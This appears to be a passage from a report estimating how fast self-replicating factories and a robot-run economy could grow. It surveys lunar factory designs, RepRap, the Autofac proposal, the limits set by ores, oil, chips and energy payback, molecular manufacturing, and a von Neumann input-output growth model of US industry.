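*Feasibility* gives a closure of 90 to 96 percent, meaning a factory could make that share of its own mass. The range comes from earlier studies of space factories that would not have copied themselves. For each 100-ton copy, Earth would have to send the other 4 to 10 tons as "vitamins", parts the factory could not make, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. People on Earth could also direct the machines by remote control.

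The team proposed to test the idea in four phases. In phase A, a robot arm assembles a copy of itself from supplied subassemblies, loads its program into the copy and turns it on. The copy must then build a third robot, a step the team called the fertility test. Freitas and Merkle describe a version in which every subassembly lies in a known position in a labelled bin, so the robot hardly needs to check what it picks up. In phase B, the system also assembles useful products. In phase C, it receives only metal bars, sheets and ingots, so it has to make its own parts and the machines that make them. In phase D, it receives only ores and soil. The team expected phase C to be much harder than A and B, and phase D to be harder still.

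### Designs since 1980

The team was unsure whether factories that copy themselves without any people would be profitable on Earth. In NASA's view, their main advantage is that they can work where there is no workforce. The report also describes a small desert machine that the physicist Freeman Dyson imagined in 1979. It would run on sunlight, produce electricity and build copies of itself, mostly from the silicon and aluminium in ordinary rocks. The descendants of a single machine would generate ten times as much power as the United States did then.

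In 1995 the physicists Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt turned a similar idea into an engineering proposal for a colony of many small, specialised machines in a desert, with sunlight, air and ordinary soil as inputs. High-temperature reactions with carbon would strip the oxygen from the soil's minerals and help separate the metals and silicon. The colony as a whole would grow exponentially and could generate power or remove carbon dioxide from the air on a huge scale. This is a phase D design. Separating elements and making solar cells take a great deal of energy, which would lengthen the colony's energy payback time.

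*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) proposes a much smaller seed that does not copy itself exactly. The first set of lunar equipment would weigh 7.7 tonnes and include excavators, chemical plants, a metal refinery, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots that people steer from Earth. Running 70 percent of the time, it could make about 25 tonnes of parts a year. The second generation would be cruder and 2.5 times as heavy, because early lunar alloys would be poor. Later generations would improve, and the share of electronics made on the Moon would rise from 90 percent in the third to 100 percent in the sixth.

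In the model, the lunar industry grows to 40,000 tonnes of equipment and 100,000 robots if a new generation appears every two years and a total of 41 tonnes comes from Earth. At half the manufacturing rate, 12 tonnes from Earth would be enough, but the industry would reach only 156 tonnes.

To find the copying time, Metzger and colleagues divide the mass of a set by the rate at which it makes parts. They assume half a kilogram an hour for each printer, although commercial printers at the time made only 0.10 to 0.15. At those speeds, a generation could take ten years. Adding printers helps only up to a point, because each one must also be copied. Even a factory made up entirely of 300-kilogram printers, each making 0.1 kilograms an hour for 70 percent of the time, would need about six months to print its own weight (the paper gives three months). They propose printing moulds and casting most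 of the parts.

The model leaves out the cost of developing the technology. It also depends on robots that can build chipmaking machines on the Moon as easily as people build them on Earth. Without such robots, Earth would have to send ever more electronics to the Moon.

Shubov (2021), in *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System*, thinks a fully autonomous factory may need technology centuries away, and proposes a self-replicating factory that people would run on site or remotely. It would make simple machines and import the complicated ones. Shubov notes that most industrial machines produce their own weight in products within a few days. A pipe mill, however, makes only pipe, not the other parts needed to build another pipe mill. A whole factory takes far longer to copy itself because much of what its machines produce goes into making other things. Shubov also suggests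 that designing the shaping and assembly equipment alone might take hundreds of thousands of expert-years. The crew would have to grow along with the factory, so a shortage of workers would limit its expansion, as it does in ordinary economies.

Space Settlement Progress' *Bridging the silicon gap for autonomous lunar manufacturing* describes a lunar design by Yordanov and Sotirov that puts the imported processors and precision instruments in one protected central machine, which makes parts from lunar soil. This keeps imports small. But as long as there is only one central machine, the number of other machines can grow only as fast as it makes parts, so growth is linear.

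On Earth, a company called Science Network has offered something close to a guided factory. Freitas and Merkle describe a $3.2 million assembly plant that could make more than 700 kinds of small factory, at a stated rate of 1,872 a year. Many of the small factories would fit in a shipping container, and all would be run by workers. They include factories for machine tools, ball bearings and electrical generators. Freitas and Merkle could not find out whether the small factories could together build a second assembly plant, but they think it plausible.

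### Robots that assemble copies from finished modules

Laboratory devices have come much closer to copying themselves without help, because they start from finished parts. By 1959 the chemist Homer Jacobson had built a model railway whose carriages assembled a copy of a short train on a siding. By then the geneticist Lionel Penrose had also made blocks that, when shaken, hooked together in pairs only if a linked pair was already among them.

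In 2005 Zykov and colleagues at Cornell University described in *Nature* a robot made of four identical cubes, each about 10 centimetres across. Every cube contains a motor, a processor with the full instructions, and electromagnets that grip neighbouring cubes. A tower of four cubes bends over, picks up new cubes at fixed loading points and stacks them into a second tower, which helps to complete itself. This takes about two and a half minutes, provided people keep putting cubes at the loading points. In the same year Griffith and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used programmable tiles that drifted on an air table. A string of five tiles copied itself by latching on to suitable tiles as they floated past.

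With an unlimited supply of cubes, a robot that copied itself every two and a half minutes would have about 17 million descendants after an hour. They would contain 67 million cubes, which would have to be made separately because the robots could only assemble them.

Copying from modules is easier than copying from raw material because the parts list is short. The Cornell robot is built from one kind of part, a cube, and needs to do little more than pick up cubes and put them in place. To make the cubes as well, it would have to wind motors, mould cases, produce circuit boards and fabricate processors, and also make the tools and materials for each of those jobs. That work belongs to phases C and D. The Cornell experiment belongs to phase A and shows only that final assembly can be very quick.

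In *Robot Metabolism* (*Science Advances*, 2025), Wyder and colleagues at Columbia University built robots that grow instead of copying themselves. The robots are made of bars that lengthen and shorten and have magnets at their ends. The bars crawl towards each other, join into flat shapes and fold up into three-dimensional ones. One robot, a tetrahedron, added an extra bar, used it like a walking stick and moved downhill about two-thirds faster. The robots can also replace damaged parts and reuse bars from other robots, which might reduce how much equipment a factory has to replace, but they cannot make new bars.

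### RepRap

RepRap is a 3D printer that the engineer Adrian Bowyer and colleagues at the University of Bath designed for anyone to build. It can print parts for another RepRap from plastic filament, a cheap and simple material, but it cannot assemble them. In 2008, a RepRap that people had assembled using parts printed by another began printing parts for a third. Builders still have to buy the motors, electronics, metal rods, bearings, screws and heated nozzle.

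The Foresight Institute's *feynmans path to nanotech part 3* estimates that RepRap does about a quarter of what self-replication takes. The printer makes around 50 percent of its own parts, but people do the assembly, which accounts for half of the work, so every copy takes up some of a person's time. The share is less than a quarter by value, because the printed half consists of brackets and other plastic fittings, while the half that people buy includes everything that heats, computes or drives the machine. The article suggests combining a printer with a milling machine, which can finish surfaces more precisely, to get closer to full closure.

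### The machine-shop proposal

A machine shop can make most of the metal parts that RepRap cannot. The engineer Carl Feynman (2024) builds on this in *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, a proposal on the online forum LessWrong. His "Autofac" would be a metal shed of about one cubic metre that weighs 50 kilograms. It would contain a two-armed robot 30 centimetres tall, a computer-controlled milling machine and lathe, a tool grinder that can also make ball bearings, a motor winder, a heat-treating oven, a press, and machines for rolling screw threads, drawing wire and rolling sheet metal. An AI model in a distant data centre would direct the work, with a person helping when it gets stuck. In about a month, the machine would turn 60 kilograms of steel castings, electronics and other parts into a copy of itself and a can of waste. It could do this at least seven times before wearing out.

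Feynman estimates the copying time by starting with an ordinary machine shop and one machinist. Subtracting the price of the steel from the price of all the machines, and treating the rest as wages, gives about one year of work to build a second shop. A professional machinist whom Feynman consulted gave a similar figure. A robot can work around the clock, about four times as many hours as a person, but Feynman doubles the resulting time because the robot is clumsy. This gives about six months for a full-size automated shop.

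The rest of the gain comes from size. A cutting tool moving at the same speed in metres per second finishes a part one-fifth as long in one-fifth of the time. The part and the shop both weigh 1/125 as much, so the small shop copies itself five times as fast, in about five weeks. Together, 125 small shops weigh as much as one large shop and produce five times as much. Machines could therefore multiply at the small size and build larger machines at the end.

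The table compares designs by how much each makes in a year relative to its own mass. The weight of the full-size shop follows from the scaling rule.

| Design | Mass (tonnes) | Parts made per year (tonnes) | Yearly output ÷ mass | Starts from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar seed of 1980 | 63–146 | 100 | 0.7–1.6 | Soil, sunlight, some parts from Earth |
| Metzger and colleagues, first set | 7.7 | 25 | 3 | Soil, sunlight, imported electronics and robots |
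| Machine shop with one machinist | 6 | 6 | 1 | Steel, electronics, grid power |
| Small automated shop | 0.05 | 0.5 | 10 | Steel, electronics, grid power |

The small shop makes ten times its own weight in a year partly because it starts with cast steel, while the lunar seed also has to dig, refine and build its own power supply. Feynman proposes adding a steel mill and wind turbines, but a steel mill cannot shrink as the shop can, because a small mass of molten metal loses heat too quickly. The smallest practical mill might serve 15,000 of the sheds, which together weigh about 750 tonnes. With steelmaking included, Feynman's seed is therefore several times heavier than the lunar one.

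Shrinking raises other difficulties. Motors and ovens do not scale down well, as Carl Feynman acknowledges. A part five times smaller also needs tolerances five times finer to fit equally well. In a 1959 lecture quoted by Freitas and Merkle, the physicist Richard Feynman, Carl's father, imagined tools that build ever smaller tools and warned that each step down in size requires better precision. An Autofac shrinks only once, but errors could also build up from copy to copy, so every generation would have to correct them. The estimate of one machinist-year is uncertain too. The prices manufacturers pay for machine tools reflect specialised production, and a general-purpose shop might take much longer to make one of each. Carl Feynman admits that the figure would be too low if the list of equipment missed some highly productive machine.

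If a shed can copy itself in five weeks, one shed becomes about a thousand in a year and a billion in three. Wearing out after seven copies would hardly slow the growth, since most sheds at any moment would be new. But each shed uses 3 kilowatts continuously, so a billion would need 3 terawatts, not far below the world's present electricity generation.

The main criticism of the proposal concerned the parts that the machine cannot make. Feynman estimates that its inputs by weight are 92 percent steel, 6 percent lubricant and cutting fluid, and 2 percent everything else, such as copper wire, insulation, grinding wheels and all the electronics. Critics answered that weight is the wrong measure because steel is cheap and easy to make and shape. Judged by price or by the number of people needed to produce them, they argued, the bought-in parts are harder to make than the rest of the machine.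 They added that such a machine has been technically possible for decades if people steer it remotely, but that it could not compete on cost with specialised factories.

Feynman calls the other materials, about a kilogram per machine, the "starter pack" and hopes mass production will make them cheap. For the number of machines to double from half a billion to a billion, suppliers would have to deliver half a billion packs in five weeks. Phone makers worldwide ship a little over 100 million smartphones in that time. Unless the machines could make the contents of the pack themselves, their numbers would grow only as fast as the electronics industry could expand.

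## Materials and energy: the physical objections

Carl Feynman's sheds would run short of electronics long before they ran short of iron. Sceptics argue that even if factories can copy themselves, they may not get ore, fuel, purified materials and sunlight fast enough for the economy to double every year. Geologists and engineers have measured most of the quantities involved, so it is possible to estimate how much each shortage would slow growth.

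### Poorer ores

Mining companies dig up the richest deposits first. The average copper ore contained about 2 percent copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5 percent now, so producing a tonne of copper takes about 200 tonnes of ore instead of 50. Part 1 of Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* therefore assumes that the equipment needed to mine a tonne of metal doubles whenever the grade halves. Smelting does not need more equipment, because mines concentrate their ore to about the same grade before smelting. Between 2003 and 2013, the grade of Chilean copper ore fell by a quarter and the mines' energy use rose by 46 percent.

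Nearly all the copper that people have ever mined, about 800 million tonnes, is still in use in cables, buildings and machines. Doubling the stock of those things would mean mining as much again. By then, Binder estimates, miners would be working ore with 0.37 percent copper and would need 1.4 times as much equipment per tonne as today. The grade would fall to 0.25 percent in an economy five times as large as today's, and to 0.15 percent in one ten times as large, where miners would need 3.3 times as much equipment per tonne. An economy that doubled every year would grow tenfold in three years and four months.

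Copper becomes far harder to extract from rock that contains less than about 0.1 percent of it. The geologist Brian Skinner argued in 1976 that scarce metals occur in two forms. In richer rock, copper forms separate grains that a mill can recover after crushing. In ordinary rock, single copper atoms sit inside the crystals of other minerals, and extracting them requires breaking down the whole rock chemically, which takes an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. There may not be enough copper in the richer rock for an economy ten times as large. Ten times the present stock would contain 8 billion tonnes, 7.2 billion of them newly mined, while estimates of all copper resources, including undiscovered ones, come to 5 or 6 billion. Binder concedes that smooth extrapolation probably fails at this point.

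Aluminium could replace copper in most electrical uses. It makes up about 8 percent of the Earth's crust and, like iron, has no such barrier. An aluminium cable needs 1.6 times the cross-section of a copper one to carry the same current, but it weighs half as much, and most overhead power lines already use it. Aluminium motors are about 1.3 times as large and heavy as copper ones. But smelting a tonne of aluminium takes about 15 megawatt-hours of electricity, so replacing copper would ease the shortage of copper ore but increase demand for electricity.

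Dysprosium is harder to replace. Manufacturers add it to the strong magnets in electric motors, where it makes up 2 to 4 percent of the mass and keeps the magnets working when hot. It is a small fraction of the rare earth elements it occurs with. If demand for magnets rose to five to ten times today's level, miners would have to process 50 to 100 tonnes of material for each tonne of dysprosium and store or dump what they couldn't sell. Ferrite magnets need no rare earths but store about a tenth as much energy. Binder estimates that the equipment needed per tonne would rise fourfold in an economy five times as large, and sevenfold in one ten times as large. This would affect robot makers sooner than most industries because a humanoid robot has dozens of motors.

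To find out how much all this would slow growth, Binder raised the equipment needs of each kind of mining in a model of the US economy (explained in the next section). If machines do all the work, plants run around the clock and nobody consumes anything, the model economy grows at a rate of 0.79 a year and doubles in 10.6 months. The table shows how many months the economy takes to double when mining needs more equipment.

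| Mining that needs more equipment | 2 times | 5 times | 10 times | 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper, nickel, lead and zinc | 10.6 | 10.7 | 10.8 | 11.1 |
| Iron, gold, silver and other ores | 10.7 | 11.1 | 11.7 | 12.9 |
| Coal | 10.6 | 10.8 | 11.1 | 11.8 |
| Oil and gas | 11.4 | 14.3 | 20 | 36 |
| All mining | 12 | 17 | 26 | 50 |

Metals matter little because mining accounts for only about 4 percent of the supply chain for new equipment and buildings. For the first few doublings, Binder considers increases of two- to threefold for copper and similar metals and 1.5-fold for iron realistic. These increases would make the economy take about eight days longer to double.

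However, the model treats every shortage only as a higher cost. It includes no separate delay for finding a deposit and opening a mine, and it assumes that poorer ore is always available, though the copper figures cast doubt on this for an economy ten times as large. On the other hand, it assumes that designers keep using the same metals in the same amounts, however expensive they become.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers a much larger expansion, in which solar panels cover 2 percent of the oceans. Present solar plants use 5.5 tonnes of copper per megawatt. At that rate, the panels would need 20 billion tonnes, about three times the known and estimated resources. The paper's answer is that the Earth's crust contains more than a hundred trillion tonnes. But the crust averages only 0.006 percent copper, far below Skinner's barrier, so extracting it could take hundreds of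 times as much energy per tonne as extracting it from ore. A better reply is that future solar plants could use less copper, since the minimal design discussed below needs less than one tonne per megawatt.

### Oil, gas and what could replace them

Expensive oil and gas slow growth far more than expensive metals, and oil would run short sooner than metals. People have extracted about 1,570 billion barrels of oil, and present technology could recover about 1,500 billion more. Binder estimates that a third of past production, some 500 billion barrels, went into building the factories, roads and machines that exist now. Building as much again would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, including the fuel burned along the way. An economy five times as large would need 2,500 to 3,500 billion, more than the recoverable supply. If the economy doubled every year, oil would run short in the third year.

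Natural gas would last until the economy had grown eight- to tenfold, since people have used only 16 percent of it. Coal would last through many doublings, but burning that much would be catastrophic for the climate. Binder therefore also calculates growth for economies that run on electricity, using costs projected for 2030.

| Source of power | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
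| Fossil fuels at present costs | 0.79 | 10.5 months |
| Solar without storage | 0.68 | 12 months |
| Wind without storage | 0.65 | 13 months |
| Fossil fuels, oil and gas needing 5 times the equipment | 0.58 | 14 months |
| Nuclear | 0.50 | 17 months |
| Solar with four hours of batteries | 0.45 | 18 months |

At 2023 costs, solar with batteries gives a growth rate of 0.37 a year, or a doubling every 22 months. Solar and nuclear plants slow growth because they need more equipment per unit of power than gas or coal plants. But switching to electricity saves energy, because an electric motor wastes much less than an engine. Binder assumes one unit of electricity replaces three of fuel.

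These figures are probably somewhat optimistic. Each row is for a whole grid running on one source, without the extra transmission lines and backup that a real grid needs. The factories in the model also run around the clock, and four hours of batteries would not power them through the night. Even so, doing without fossil fuels lengthens the doubling time from under a year to a year and a half or two years, which is still many times faster than any large economy has ever grown.

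### Chips, pure materials and precise parts

Some inputs are scarce because they are hard to make, even though their raw materials are abundant. Silicon is one of the most common elements in the Earth's crust, but chipmakers need it with less than about one foreign atom in a billion. Sand is far less pure, so the silicon has to be chemically purified several times, and every pipe, gas and tank used must be clean enough not to contaminate it. The factory therefore has to make many other very pure substances first. A simpler version of this problem came up with the list of elements in NASA's lunar study.

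Small errors compound over a long manufacturing process. Making an advanced chip takes roughly a thousand steps. If each step succeeds 99.99 percent of the time, 90 percent of the chips work. If the success rate per step falls to 99.9 percent, only 37 percent work, and at 99 percent only about one in 23,000 does. A copy of a chip factory that is slightly worse than the original at every step may therefore produce almost no working chips, whereas a slightly worse steel mill still produces steel. Chipmakers spend months or years finding and removing such errors in a new plant. AI might shorten that work, but nobody has tried it on a plant built entirely by machines.

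Some processes are also hard to speed up. Refining copper or nickel with an electric current takes about a week, because a stronger current makes the metal grow in spikes. Silicon carbide is better than silicon for high-power switches, but its crystals grow so slowly that Binder left it out of a fast-growing power system and accepted heavier equipment.

Making precise mechanical parts doesn't require a still more precise machine. The balls in a good bearing have to be round to a small fraction of a micrometre, but toolmakers have long used less precise tools to make more precise parts. For example, if they rub three metal plates against each other in turn, all three become flat, even though none was flat to begin with. Making such parts takes time, skill and careful measurement, and high-performance magnets add the dysprosium problem, but these difficulties don't prevent a factory from copying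 its parts.

Binder doubts that chips would hold up growth. Posting as djbinder in an online discussion, Binder argued that semiconductor plants make up only a small share of the physical capital that a fast-growing economy needs, even on pessimistic cost assumptions, and that long lead times matter little because firms can start making more chips earlier. Binder admitted that a bottleneck might be hidden inside one of the model's larger sectors, and that growth could slow a great deal, though probably not for long, if AI systems needed 1,000 times more computation than assumed.

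The argument about lead times works if the economy doubles every year, but it fails at much shorter doubling times. Chips take about three months to make, so with yearly doubling, chipmakers would have to start 19 percent more chips than they currently needed to meet demand three months later. If the economy doubled every 16 days, they would have to start about fifty times as many chips as they needed that day, and chip plants would no longer be a small part of the economy.

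The argument about cost shares is weaker. A part that makes up a small share of cost can still stop production when it is missing, like the weak links Jones and Tonetti describe. Chip prices reflect the costs of existing companies with established suppliers and decades of experience. We can't infer from them how long machines would take to reproduce that whole supply chain, or how quickly the few firms that make the most advanced chipmaking equipment could multiply their output.

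### Energy payback time

In Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates that if an economy ran on solar panels like today's, its power supply would take about 1.6 years to generate as much energy as was used to build it, including the energy used by every supplier along the chain. This payback time is much longer than any other sector's. Machine-tool makers need about a month to replace their own output. Power supply alone would therefore keep the economy from doubling in less than 13 months.

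Today's solar panels are heavy because owners expect them to last 25 years. Binder reasoned that a power supply that doubles every few weeks soon consists almost entirely of new equipment, and so designed a system that would last only one year. Its panel is a plastic film weighing about 100 grams per square metre, which robots would roll out and staple to the ground. The system stores power for the night in batteries that rust iron and turn it back into metal, and an aluminium line carries the power 1,000 kilometres.

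Each watt of steady supply from this system takes 0.90 megajoules to build, including 0.15 megajoules for the panel, 0.17 for the batteries, and 0.57 for the cables, converters and transmission line. One watt delivers 0.0864 megajoules a day, so the system generates the energy used to build it in 10.4 days. If manufacturers could make each material with the thermodynamic minimum energy, this would take 3.4 days. Iron and aluminium producers already use no more than about twice their minimum, so there is more to gain from using less material than from making it more efficiently.

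The factories that make the system need energy too. A smelter that runs for twenty years spreads the energy that went into building it over twenty years of metal. When everything grows at a rate of g per day, the average smelter is only 1/g days old, so each tonne of metal has to carry far more of the smelter's cost. Binder sized the lightest plants that could do each step and found that together they add 154 × g days to the payback time. The fastest possible growth rate then satisfies

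g × (10.4 + 154g) = 1

which gives 5.4 percent a day, or a doubling every 13 days. Allowing for the time that materials spend in processing and that builders need to put up the factories lengthens this to 16 days. With plants as heavy as today's, before counting delays, it would be about a month. Across four variants of the design, the doubling time stays between about ten days and a month even if every shipment between plants takes twelve days.

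Nobody has built this system, which Binder worked out with the help of an AI model. It assumes unlimited robot labour, solar cells with two layers of perovskite, which manufacturers have not yet made at scale, and a battery catalyst that laboratories have tested for only hundreds of hours. The cells would need more caesium and iodine than today's reserves contain before the system reached 100 terawatts, about five and a half times the world's present power use. A system that started at the present level of use and doubled every 16 days would reach 100 terawatts in about six weeks. Seawater contains plenty of iodine, and Binder expects designers could do without caesium.

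More importantly, the calculation covers only power. Robots, vehicles and chips have longer supply chains, and Binder thinks they might limit growth more than energy would. One version of the model keeps present production methods but leaves out the equipment that exists only to serve human workers. In that version, the economy's doubling time would fall from about seven months to five and a half if energy were free, and machine tools and steel would then limit growth. The 16-day figure therefore removes one objection to very fast growth, at least on paper, but gives no reason to expect the economy to double every 16 days.

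### Molecular manufacturing

Smaller machines finish their work sooner, which is why Feynman's sheds are small. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed molecule-sized machines, called assemblers, that would build products by pressing reactive molecules together at exact positions. In his later designs, the assemblers are fixed inside a desktop nanofactory, where conveyors carry small parts to larger machines that join them. The products can include another nanofactory. Drexler argues that parts a million times smaller can move a million times as often, so a given mass of machinery produces a million times as much. If so, a factory could make its own weight in products very quickly, and the time it took to copy itself would depend on feedstock, energy and heat removal.

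The Nobel-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued in 2001 that molecular assemblers were impossible for two reasons. To control a reaction, an assembler would have to hold every atom involved, but its fingers are also made of atoms and would not all fit in so small a space (the "fat fingers" problem). Atoms would also bond to the fingers and not let go (the "sticky fingers" problem). Freitas and Merkle point out that both are objections to building with single molecules, not to self-replication.

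*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces an exchange of letters between Drexler and Smalley. Drexler answered that assemblers need no fingers for individual atoms. The machine holds a whole molecule, and its atoms stay in place because they are bonded to their neighbours, as they do when an enzyme brings molecules together. Smalley objected that enzymes work only in water, and that a machine that depended on water could make flesh and wood but not steel, silicon or copper. Drexler replied that the machines would use neither enzymes nor water. Holding the reactants in the right place would prevent most unwanted reactions, and where it did not, designers could choose other reactants. Smalley thought the list of reactions that would work reliably this way was bound to be "very, very short".

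Smalley's claim about water has not held up well. Chemists already deposit diamond and semiconductors from hot gases, without water. Drexler wrote in 2004 that some scientists shared Smalley's conclusion but none would endorse the argument about water, according to Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*. Smalley's prediction of a short list is a more serious objection, because only experiments can refute it.

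The physicist Richard Jones offers a different criticism. In *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, a post on the blog Soft Machines, Jones accepts that machines the size of single molecules are possible, since living cells are full of them. But cells use soft, floppy machines that work in water, whereas Drexler's are rigid, like tiny versions of ordinary machinery. The Kurzweil Library's *The future of nanotechnology* (2004) summarises Jones's reasons for doubting that rigid ones would work. At that scale, heat makes parts jostle constantly, surfaces stick strongly to each other, and liquids behave as if they were very thick. Working in a vacuum would avoid the last problem but not the first two. Jones recommends using biology's molecular motors or its design methods instead. The Nanofactory Collaboration, which aims to build such a factory, has kept a list of unsolved technical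 problems since 2001 and has added Jones's criticisms to it.

For two decades neither side had much experimental evidence. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2025) describes a method that has begun to change that. An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope moves a sharp tip over a flat surface. In the inverted version, tall molecules stand on the surface and a flat-topped silicon chip moves above them. Each molecule serves as a probe for imaging the chip and as a tool for adding or removing its atoms. After using one molecule, the operators move the chip to the next.

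Researchers at CBN Nano Technologies in Ottawa have since used the method to build small structures, with Freitas and Merkle among the co-authors. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) describes how they placed pairs of carbon atoms one after another on a silicon surface covered with hydrogen. They first removed hydrogen from the target spots so that the carbon could bond only there. One X-shaped pattern contains 18 carbon atoms. They also added carbon to carbon already in place, which makes a structure grow away from the surface. In a sequence of four steps, the steps succeeded in 93, 97, 92 and 84 percent of attempts. At those rates, all four would succeed about 70 percent of the time.

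In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) worked on bare silicon. The tool left carbon behind in 54 percent of attempts and often removed a silicon atom instead, which limited them to about five steps in a row. They then replaced one germanium atom in the tool with carbon, which strengthened the bond that had been breaking, and also shortened the tool's legs. The new tool removed silicon in all 163 attempts, and they used it to cut patterns of about ten atoms.

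Smalley was right that pushing two molecules together often gives the wrong reaction, but these results also support Drexler's answer that designers can change the tool or prepare the surface until they get the right one. The list of reliable reactions is still short, and 163 successes are compatible with a true success rate of 98 percent, at which a sequence of a hundred steps would succeed only about one time in eight. A nanofactory would need to perform vastly more steps and to detect and correct mistakes. Blue and colleagues picked up some stray silicon atoms, which they regard as a first form of error correction. The experiments took place in a vacuum at 4 or 77 degrees above absolute zero, where molecules hardly jostle, so they do not test Jones's main objection. They also needed an operator and a room-sized microscope to place a few atoms, so they are far from showing that a machine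 could build other machines.

### Living things as evidence of speed

Living things already copy themselves much faster than any factory could. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the bacterium *Vibrio natriegens* can double in under ten minutes, duckweed (a small floating plant) doubles in under 48 hours, and fruit flies can double their mass in less than a week. Forethought adds rats, which take about six weeks in good conditions. It also calculates that one pair of fruit flies could in principle become 202 adults in eight days, since a female lays up to 100 eggs a day and an egg takes a week to become an adult.

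These examples show that self-copying does not have to be slow. Duckweed is the most instructive because it starts from air, water, sunlight and a few dissolved minerals, whereas flies and rats eat food that other organisms have made. Its thin leaves quickly capture as much energy as it took to make them, just as Binder's plastic panels would.

But living things make only more of themselves, mostly from carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, in water and at mild temperatures. None of them smelts metal or produces electricity for others to use. Forethought therefore sets bacteria aside as too simple to build an industrial economy, and considers animals with brains instead. Fruit flies have brains, but nobody can program them to make machine tools instead of breeding. Rats are more capable, but their populations take about 30 times as long to double as those of the fruit flies Forethought considers.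 A factory that had to make steel, chips and as many moving parts as a rat has might take even longer, and there is no biological evidence of how much longer.

Forethought nevertheless puts the limit for robots at a doubling time of days or weeks. It also extrapolates past declines in manufacturing costs to about a hundred trillion robots, which would use 5 percent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. This gives a doubling time of a few hours in its middle case and a few days in its cautious one. But the cost figures come from industries that expanded far less than the billionfold growth this assumes, and they don't account for energy payback. Even the fastest of Binder's four power systems, with no batteries or long-distance transmission, would take nine days to double once factories and delays are counted.

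## How fast existing industry could copy itself, from national accounts

Doubling times of hours or days would require technology that nobody has built. Existing industry is a better guide to the nearer future because it already makes copies of itself with the help of workers. Government statisticians record what each industry buys and owns. We can use these records to estimate how fast industry could copy itself if machines did the workers' part and nothing else changed.

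### Input-output tables

An input-output table is a national account of what every industry buys from every other industry. Each row lists the buyers of one industry's products, and each column lists what one industry buys. According to *The Leontief-BLS partnership* (Kohli, 2001), the economist Wassily Leontief began compiling such a table for the United States at Harvard in 1932. In the table for 1929, carmakers produced $5,454 million of cars and bought $548 million of iron and steel goods, or about ten cents' worth per dollar of cars.

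In *Input-Output Economics*, Leontief (1951) argued that engineering or custom fixes most ratios of an industry's inputs to its output, so economists can use one year's ratios to estimate what industries will need in another. They can also use the ratios to trace a purchase through the whole chain of suppliers. Carmakers buy glass, glassmakers buy fuel and fuel companies buy vehicles, so making more cars creates a little extra demand for cars. The Harvard Mark II computer took 56 hours to do this calculation for 42 industries.

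An industry needs equipment as well as materials. In Kohli's example, a bakery needs more flour to make more bread, but not necessarily more ovens. When the US Bureau of Labor Statistics hired Leontief in 1941 and built a table for 1939, its staff therefore moved purchases of equipment and buildings into a separate column. Working out how fast industry could grow requires knowing both the materials each industry uses up in a year and the equipment it must have in place.

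### The von Neumann growth rate

The von Neumann growth rate is the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes. Von Neumann, whose self-copying machine is discussed earlier in this report, also worked out how to calculate this rate.

Suppose an economy makes only steel and machines, and robots do all the work. Making one tonne of steel a year requires half a machine. Making one machine a year requires one machine in place and one tonne of steel, so it uses one machine in the machine shops and half a machine in the steelworks. An economy with 150 machines can therefore build 100 a year, and its stock grows at a continuous rate of 67 percent a year, assuming new machines start contributing as soon as they are finished. After a year the economy has 1.95 times as many machines, and the stock doubles in about twelve and a half months.

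It reaches this rate only if two-thirds of the machines are in the machine shops and one-third in the steelworks. With 75 machines in each, the steelworks would make twice as much steel as the machine shops could use, and the stock would grow at only 50 percent a year until the owners put enough new machines into the machine shops.

If a tenth of the machines wear out each year, growth falls from 67 to 57 percent. Delays also slow it. Suppose that nothing wears out but every new machine takes half a year to enter service. The machines that start work today were then built by the smaller stock of half a year ago, and the growth rate g satisfies

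g × e^(g/2) = 0.67

which gives 51.5 percent. Delays matter more the faster an economy could otherwise grow. If every machine did ten times as much work, growth without delays would be ten times as fast, but with the half-year delay it would only be a little more than four times as fast.

A real economy has hundreds of products instead of two. For each of them, the following account has to balance:

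output = materials used up + replacements for worn-out equipment + g × equipment in place

Only one growth rate balances all the accounts with a positive output of every product. The same calculation gives the mix of industries that can sustain that rate.

### Binder's calculation for the United States

Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* applies this method to 398 US industries. Binder took the data on materials from the 2017 input-output table, the latest with that much detail. The data on equipment, buildings and rates of wear came from the national accounts of fixed assets. The private buildings and equipment are worth about $27 trillion. Binder added $7 trillion of public roads, water systems and power utilities, because private firms could not operate without them. The model economy does not trade with other countries, and at first nobody in it consumes anything.

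The table shows the growth rate per year as Binder adds one assumption after another.

| Assumptions added | Present working hours | Round the clock, with normal stops | No stops at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing at estimated cost | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Mining, oil and gas need twice the equipment | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Construction lags | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
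| People consume part of the output | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

With free labour and present working hours, the economy doubles in about 14 months. To include the cost of labour, Binder assumes that a $30,000 robot working around the clock puts in the hours of about four people. Replacing each dollar of annual wages for physical work then takes about ten cents' worth of robot. All work, physical or not, also needs computing. A server with eight AI chips costs about $425,000, including its share of the data centre, and in Binder's central estimate it provides enough computing to replace the thinking of 130 workers. That adds about five cents of equipment per dollar of annual wages. These costs barely slow growth. If robots and computing each cost ten times as much, the growth rate at present hours would drop from 0.56 to 0.33 a year, and doubling would take about two years. A tenfold error is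 quite possible, at least for computing, since estimates of how much computation matches a human brain span a factor of ten thousand.

Working hours make a bigger difference. The US Census Bureau asks manufacturers how much they could produce in a national emergency if they ran day and night, with the usual stops for maintenance and cooling. Binder uses the answers for the middle column and expects robot factories to fall between the middle and last columns.

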